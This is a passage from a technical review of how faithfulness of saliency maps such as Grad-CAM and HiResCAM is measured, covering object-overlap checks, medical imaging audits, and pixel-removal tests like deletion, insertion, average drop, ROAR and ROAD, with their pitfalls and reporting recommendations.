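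Coarseness explains part of this result. When the object covered more than 1,000 pixels, about 6% of the image, Grad-CAM's share rose to 29%. Averaging probably explains some of the rest. The question determines which object matters, so the head has to treat the same feature differently in different places, and a single weight per feature map can't represent those differences.

Only 32% of Grad-CAM's brightness fell on any object in the scene, so about two thirds was on the empty surface. This is a serious fault in a picture meant to show where the evidence is. It's less clear that the cells themselves were wrong, because a cell over the surface can respond to an object nearby. The objects also cast shadows, which the network could have used to judge shape.

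The benchmark assumes that the network looks at the object it is asked about. To check this, the researchers repeated the analysis with only questions about colour, which the network can hardly answer without looking at the object. Grad-CAM's share was still 9%.

Guided backpropagation's good result is hard to reconcile with the fourth view. Roughly 80% of the brightness it placed on objects was on the right one, which a simple edge detector couldn't achieve. The paper concludes that randomisation tests are too far removed from the actual prediction to rank methods reliably. Another possibility is that guided backpropagation is good at finding the place that mattered here, which is all the benchmark checks, but poor at showing which class the evidence there supports.

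### Polyps in colonoscopy images

Medical researchers usually have an outline of the lesion but no record of what the classifier used. The audit by Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco is a good example of how far an outline can take them. For the 172 high-scoring images, three other methods and two simple baselines put the earlier figures for Grad-CAM and HiResCAM in context:

| Map | Brightest point outside the polyp |
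|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 4.1% |
| HiResCAM | 5.8% |
| Centre of the image | 47.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 50.6% |
| XGrad-CAM | 54.7% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 62.2% |
| Random map | 82.6% |

The outlines do show that the maps disagree. Grad-CAM's peak was outside the polyp in 87 images and HiResCAM's in 10, so in at least 77 of the 172 images only one method's peak was inside the polyp. A doctor could interpret the same prediction differently depending on which map the software drew.

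The outlines also show that pointing at the middle of the image finds the polyp slightly more often than Grad-CAM does. Some overlap therefore comes simply from where polyps tend to appear. On PolypDB, a separate image collection, the five methods had average IoUs of 0.10 to 0.20, and a plain blob in the centre had 0.18.

The ranking of the methods isn't stable either. The researchers trained each of three network types three times and repeated the check on the same 172 images. Grad-CAM's rate ranged from 10.5% to 93.0% and HiResCAM's from 2.3% to 65.7%.

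Overlap can't establish which map is faithful, because the classifier may not have relied on the polyp. Only 19 of the 721 polyp training images showed ordinary polyps. The rest showed polyps that doctors had lifted and dyed before removal. In the test set, the classifier recognised 98% of the dyed polyps but only two of the six ordinary ones, and all 18 of its false alarms were on dyed tissue where a doctor had removed a polyp. It had probably learned to detect the dye or something else that goes with the procedure. The 172 images all showed ordinary polyps. If the classifier gave one of them a high score because of something elsewhere in the picture, a faithful map would peak outside the polyp and count as a failure.

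A map can also overlap the polyp well without explaining the prediction. Eigen-CAM had the lowest failure rate, but it doesn't use the class, so it would produce the same map for "polyp" and "no polyp".

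## Can removing pixels show which map is faithful?

An outline of the object can't settle which map is faithful, so removal tests hide pixels and measure how the classifier's score changes. If a map ranks the pixels correctly, hiding the highest-ranked ones should lower the class score quickly. These tests need no outlines or specially built images, and they work with any network. But the result depends heavily on what replaces the hidden pixels (the filling), and blank and coarse maps can also distort the result.

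### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (2018) introduced the two standard tests, deletion and insertion. In deletion, the researcher hides pixels in steps, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records the class probability after each step. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the share of the image hidden. A small area is better because it means the probability fell early. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. A large area is better in this test because it means a few top-ranked pixels were enough to bring the probability back.

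Suppose an image has four quarters, A to D, and the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9. One map ranks the quarters A, B, C, D and another ranks them the other way round. The columns give the share of the image that the researcher has hidden or restored:

| Test and order | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion: A, B, C, D | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
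| Deletion: D, C, B, A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.675 |
| Insertion: A, B, C, D | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.675 |

Each strip under the curve is 0.25 wide and as high as the average of its two ends. For the top row, the total area is 0.25 × (0.65 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 0.30.

The last two areas are equal because restoring the quarters in one order produces the same images as hiding them in the opposite order, provided that both tests use the same filling. A random order should therefore get about the same score on both tests, which gives readers a way to check published results.

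The deletion and insertion tests favour different kinds of map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that the early steps of deletion stay close to the original image, while insertion starts far from it. When the researchers varied the grid size of their own method, sharper maps scored better on deletion and more spread-out maps scored better on insertion.

### Average drop

Average drop, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues used to compare Grad-CAM++ with Grad-CAM, measures how far the class score falls when the researcher masks the image by multiplying it by its map. Write $y_i$ for the class score on the full image $i$, $o_i$ for the score on the masked image, and $N$ for the number of images. Then

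$$\text{average drop}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\;y_i-o_i)}{y_i}.$$

If the score falls from 0.9 to 0.6 on one image, the drop is 33.3%. If it rises from 0.5 to 0.7 on another, the drop counts as zero, so the average drop for the two images is 16.7%. A lower average drop is better.

The weakness is that a map with a value of 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged and gets a perfect score of zero. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) shows this with a method called Fake-CAM, which had an average drop of 0.15% on VGG-16 and 0.38% on ResNet-50, compared with 66.42% and 32.99% for Grad-CAM.

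Average drop also depends on how quickly a map's values fade. Squaring every value in a map doesn't change the order of the pixels, so deletion and insertion give the same scores. But it turns a value of 0.5 into 0.25 and darkens the masked image, which usually increases the average drop.

Published figures for the same method can differ a lot. On VGG-16, *Revisiting The Evaluation* reports that Grad-CAM++ leads Grad-CAM by about 34 percentage points, while Chattopadhyay and colleagues found a lead of about 10 points.

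### Images unlike the training data

A photograph full of grey holes looks unlike the training data. If the class probability falls, the hidden pixels may have contained evidence for the class, or the network may be handling an unfamiliar kind of image badly. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, hid a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs with 90% of the pixels hidden reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there.

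In ROAR (remove and retrain), the researcher makes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. A larger fall in accuracy counts in favour of the method that made the maps.

Hooker and colleagues checked the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. They used the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy still fell fairly quickly as they removed features, so the ranking looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed the same until the 12 useless features were gone.

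Under ROAR, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than removing pixels in random order on three collections of photographs, and no better than a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector. Two methods that combine the gradients of 15 noisy copies of the image did far better than random. Hooker and colleagues observed that these two tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image.

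The ROAR paper acknowledges that the retrained network isn't the one the maps explain, which is a basic limitation of the method. Suppose a classifier recognises boats by the water. If the researcher removes the water, a new network can learn to recognise hulls instead. Its accuracy may then hardly fall, and a map that faithfully highlighted the water would get a poor score.

### The shape of the hole

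Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found another problem with ROAR in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Suppose a classifier must say whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, and the researcher replaces it with a grey patch. The retrained network can still answer correctly from the position of the patch, so the good map appears to have failed.

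They expressed this in terms of mutual information, $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Write $C$ for the class, $M$ for the shape of the removed region and $x'$ for the filled image. Then

$$I(x';C)=I(x';C\mid M)+I(M;C)-I(M;C\mid x').$$

The left side determines how accurate the retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the researcher wants to measure. The second is the information in the shape of the hole. The third corrects for that information, but it is zero if the network can tell exactly which pixels are missing, as it can when they are filled with plain grey.

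The leak was large. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the black-and-white shapes of the removed regions. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

An alternative, ROAD (remove and debias), fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. If some neighbours are missing too, ROAD solves for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise to make the filled pixels harder to recognise.

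Rong and colleagues ranked eight explanation methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. With a fixed filling and retraining, the two rankings were unrelated, with a correlation of −0.01. With the new filling, the correlation rose to 0.61. Retraining also mattered much less. The correlation between rankings with and without it rose from 0.15 to 0.84 for one removal order and from 0.09 to 0.94 for the other. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cuts computing time by about 99%. ROAD is a clear improvement, but agreement between two removal tests doesn't prove that either one measures faithfulness.

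### Why coarse maps have an advantage

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that both ROAR and ROAD favour blurry maps. They applied two filters to finished maps, a Gaussian blur and one that spreads each local maximum over its neighbours. Neither filter uses the model or the image, so neither can add information about how the model works. Yet across 81 comparisons, the Gaussian blur improved the ROAR result in 76 and the ROAD result in 78. The other filter improved the ROAR result in 74 and the ROAD result in 76.

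They also prove that a map can lose all its information about the model and still get a better ROAR score. In their example, an image has two pixels and the label depends only on the first. Some models lead to maps that mark the first pixel, and others to maps that mark the second. If all of these are replaced with a single map that always marks the first pixel, ROAR removes everything that predicts the label, so the score is ideal even though the map is the same for every model.

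The effect is easiest to see with no explanation method at all. Song and colleagues removed random parts of bird photographs, either as scattered pixels or as a single rectangle, and retrained a network each time:

| Share removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A retrained network can guess a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a large missing region such as a head. This gives Grad-CAM's large, smooth highlights an advantage over pixel-level maps under ROAR, whether or not they are more faithful. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports the same effect. Grad-CAM did slightly better under ROAR than the paper's own method, but smoothing that method's maps removed the difference. Blurring had no consistent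 effect on Grad-CAM in Song and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because its maps are already smooth.

### What blank and sparse maps do to the scores

A blank map gives every pixel the same value, so its deletion score depends on how the program handles ties. If the program keeps tied pixels in their stored order, it will typically hide the image row by row from the top, and the score will depend more on where the object is than on the map.

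Tests that use a threshold can give a blank map the best or worst score. Song and colleagues' procedure removes pixels with values strictly above the threshold. In a blank map, every value equals the threshold, so it removes nothing and the accuracy doesn't fall. The formula in Kibria and Lafond masks patches at or above the threshold, so a blank map would hide the whole image at the first step and get an excellent deletion score. Their reverse test masks patches strictly below the threshold, so a blank map would hide nothing and again get a perfect score. Their maps come from a transformer's attention weights and may never be blank, but anyone who reused the formulas for Grad-CAM would need to watch for blank maps.

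Sparse maps have a milder version of the problem, because the order in which tied regions are removed can change the score. Suppose a map marks only quarter A in the earlier example and leaves the other three tied at zero. If the program removes the rest in the order B, C, D, the area is 0.30 as before. If it removes them in the order D, C, B, the probabilities might be 0.9, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and the area would be 0.40.

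Average drop multiplies the image by the map, so a blank map turns the whole image black. The class probability usually falls to almost nothing, and the drop is close to 100%. The earlier "bus" example is an exception, because its confident prediction came from a bias of 5 and not from the image. If a black image activates neither feature map, the probability of "bus" rises from 94% to 99%. The drop is then zero, which correctly scores that blank map as faithful.

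Leaving blank maps out of the average makes a method look better than it is. Suppose a method gives 10 blank maps in 100 images, each with a drop of 100%, and the other 90 have an average drop of 30%. The average over all 100 images is 37%. Another method with no blank maps and an average drop of 34% is better, but it will look worse if the first method's average is reported as 30%.

### The breast MRI study

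Poolpol and colleagues give the clearest recent example of how much the filling matters. Their classifier, a vision transformer, labels each MRI scan of a single breast as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. It was right for 57% of the 116 test cases. They compared seven saliency methods, five of which make a separate map for each class, and hid patches of the scans in four ways. Two fillings, black and white, used intensities far outside the range of the scans. A third used each scan's lowest intensity. The fourth way, attention masking, excludes the hidden patches from the transformer's computation without replacing them.

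These are the areas under the deletion curves for the class-specific methods, where lower is better:

| Order of removal | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| GMAR | 0.355 | 0.376 | 0.369 | 0.412 or 0.445 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
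| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Grad-SAM, GMAR and Gradient Attention Rollout combine a transformer's attention weights with gradients. The paper gives two figures for GMAR with attention masking and doesn't explain why they differ.

With black filling, Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and the random order score almost the same. Poolpol and colleagues attribute this to the unnatural intensities of the black patches, and the random order's score supports their explanation. The study averages over three classes, so a network that gave the same output for every scan would score about one third. The random order scored 0.355, which suggests that a few black patches in any position removed most of the information about the class.

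With attention masking, the methods' 95% confidence intervals for deletion don't overlap. They are 0.314 to 0.358 for Grad-CAM, 0.390 to 0.444 for HiResCAM and 0.479 to 0.546 for the random order. Insertion gives the same ranking, with scores of 0.637 for Grad-CAM, 0.583 for HiResCAM and 0.505 for the random order. The random order's deletion and insertion scores, 0.512 and 0.505, are nearly equal, as they should be when both tests hide patches in the same way.

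Even with attention masking, the ranking depends on how the methods are compared. Over the first 30% of the removals, Gradient Attention Rollout did slightly better than Grad-CAM. The researchers also averaged each method's maps over the three classes to allow a fair comparison with methods that ignore the class. This worsened Grad-CAM's deletion score from 0.336 to 0.475 and put it behind HiResCAM, whose score barely changed, at 0.421.

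### Why HiResCAM's proof still stands

Grad-CAM's lead over HiResCAM doesn't contradict Draelos and Carin's proof that HiResCAM is faithful, because the proof covers only convolutional networks that end in a single fully connected layer. The MRI classifier uses one transformer to process the slices of a scan and another to combine them.

An exact map can also lose a deletion test in a network that does meet the conditions, because the proof concerns a logit and the test usually records a probability. Suppose two locations contribute to the logits of two classes, with no biases:

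| Location | Contribution to "dog" | Contribution to "wolf" |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 3 | 3 |
| Right | 2 | 0 |

The logits are 5 and 3, so the probability of "dog" is 88%. HiResCAM gives each location's exact contribution to the "dog" logit and ranks the left location first. Removing the left location lowers both logits by 3, so the probability stays at 88%. Removing the right location instead leaves both logits at 3, so the probability falls to 50%. A smaller area under the deletion curve counts as better. The area is 0.79 for HiResCAM's order and 0.60 for the reverse, so the exact map scores worse. If the researcher records the "dog" logit instead of the probability, HiResCAM's order scores better, with an area of 2.25 against 2.75.

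The proof also concerns cells of a feature map, whereas removal tests usually hide parts of the input. The MRI result is still useful evidence that Grad-CAM found a better order for removing patches for this classifier. It is of little use for comparing the two methods in a ResNet, where their maps are identical at the last convolutional layer.

### The sign-language study

Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, trained a small network to recognise 38 hand signs, with an accuracy of 96.37%. They then tested Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on 200 images:

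| Map | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) | Average drop (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 | Not measured |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 | 97.40% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 | 53.71% |

The Grad-CAM++ maps were compact and stayed close to the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and a little beyond. This is unusual, since Grad-CAM++ was designed to cover more of the object. The network's swish units may be responsible, because Grad-CAM++ multiplies their small negative values by positive weights, which could push many cells below zero.

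Ahmed and Syfullah conclude that the sharper maps are less faithful because they leave out evidence that the network uses from the whole hand. But average drop may simply favour larger maps. Blacking out nearly everything except the fingers produces a very strange picture, and the network might fail on it even if the fingers were the main evidence.

Deletion and insertion help distinguish between these explanations because they depend only on the order of the pixels, not on how dark the mask is. Grad-CAM did better on both. Its better result on deletion matters more, since sharp maps tend to do well on that test. So Grad-CAM++ probably left out or misplaced some of the evidence.

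But the average drop of 97.40% greatly exaggerates the fault in the Grad-CAM++ maps, which still achieved 78% of Grad-CAM's improvement over the random order on deletion and 60% on insertion. Much of the drop probably came from the darkness of the mask. The researchers could have checked this with random masks of the same total brightness, but they measured average drop only for the two methods.

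Ahmed and Syfullah describe a single blurred baseline for both tests. With the same baseline, a random order should score about the same on each, but it scored 0.211 on deletion and 0.605 on insertion. The two tests almost certainly hid the pixels in different ways, perhaps with a plain colour for deletion and the blurred image for insertion.

### When the scores disagree

The plant-disease study *AgroVisNet* used the same tests and got contradictory results. On insertion, where higher is better, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ scored 0.932 and 0.925, compared with 0.902 for a random order. On deletion, where lower is better, they scored 0.356 and 0.340, much worse than the random order's 0.225.

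The researchers attribute this to the leaf filling most of the frame, which lets the network still recognise the disease after losing a compact region. They treat insertion and average drop as the more informative tests for such images. This is reasonable, but they chose between the tests after seeing the results. Their robustness experiments suggest another cause. Strong random noise cut the network's accuracy to about 20%, whereas moderate blur did little harm. Hiding pixels at random is a lot like adding noise, so the random order may have done well on deletion by disrupting the network rather than removing evidence. The network's tolerance of blur could also explain the high insertion scores, because a blurred starting image already contains most of what the network needs.

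Insertion can also favour maps that barely depend on the class. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) reports insertion scores for four classifiers on 2,000 ImageNet images. Deconvolution beat a random order on all four, scoring 0.307 against 0.233 on the first, while occlusion maps scored below random on three. The prominent edges that deconvolution highlights probably matter to the classifier whether or not the map reflects the class, as in the earlier blurring test that favoured guided backpropagation.

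Which model appears to have the more faithful maps can also depend on the score used. Wilfling, Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2024), in *Evaluating the Quality of Saliency Maps for Distilled Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared a ResNet-50 with smaller networks on two scores that relate the fall in performance to the pixels removed. The ResNet did best on one and poorly on the other. The researchers blacked out random rectangles while training the smaller networks, so that hidden regions would be familiar in the test. An advantage over ROAR is that the network tested is the same one that the maps explain. But the ResNet was an existing network that may not have been trained this way, which would make the comparison less fair.

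Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, also compared different networks. They trained some to keep their Grad-CAM maps inside human-checked outlines of the object, and others to keep them inside rougher outlines produced by another model. The first group had a 39% smaller area under the deletion curve and a 35.3% larger area under the insertion curve. Networks that had only become more fragile would have improved on deletion but got worse on insertion, so the gain on both is decent evidence that the maps were more faithful. But they filled the hidden pixels with zeros, and their main comparison doesn't include a random pixel order, so it is hard to separate the effect of the maps from the way the networks react to missing pixels.

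A good score means even less if the method was designed to achieve it. *Metric-Guided Synthesis for Class Activation Mapping* (Luque-Cerpa, Polgreen and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches for the channel-weight formula with the best result on a chosen score. The program ran for six hours on a VGG-16 with average drop as the target. Using only gradients, it arrived at averaged gradients with the negative ones removed, which the paper equates with Grad-CAM++. This had an average drop of 20.5%, compared with 30.4% for Grad-CAM. When the program could also use the weights from Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, it added the two and reached 15.6%. It found that sum by testing many formulas against one score, not by deriving it from how the network works.

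### What a removal test should report

The most important comparison is with removing pixels in random order, but removing single pixels is a poor baseline for a coarse map. It is too easy to beat when the model is retrained, and without retraining it may beat the map by adding noise to the image. Removing random blocks the size of the map's cells would be a fairer baseline for Grad-CAM. For average drop, the equivalent is a mask with the same brightness but shuffled cells.

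Researchers should also repeat the test with several fillings, including a realistic one such as ROAD's or, for a transformer, attention masking. If the ranking of the methods changes with the filling, the test hasn't established which method is more faithful. It also helps to report the score on the fully hidden image, which shows how much the filling itself shifts the network's prediction towards or away from the class.

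The report should name the target score. A map of a logit should be tested on that logit, and a map of the difference between two class scores should be tested on that difference. The report should also say whether the class is the predicted one or the correct one, since the two differ whenever the model is wrong.

Finally, researchers should report the number of blank maps, the results with and without them, and how the program breaks ties. Breaking ties at random and averaging over several runs seems the fairest rule for deletion and insertion. A blank map then gets the same expected score as a random order, which is appropriate because it doesn't rank the pixels.
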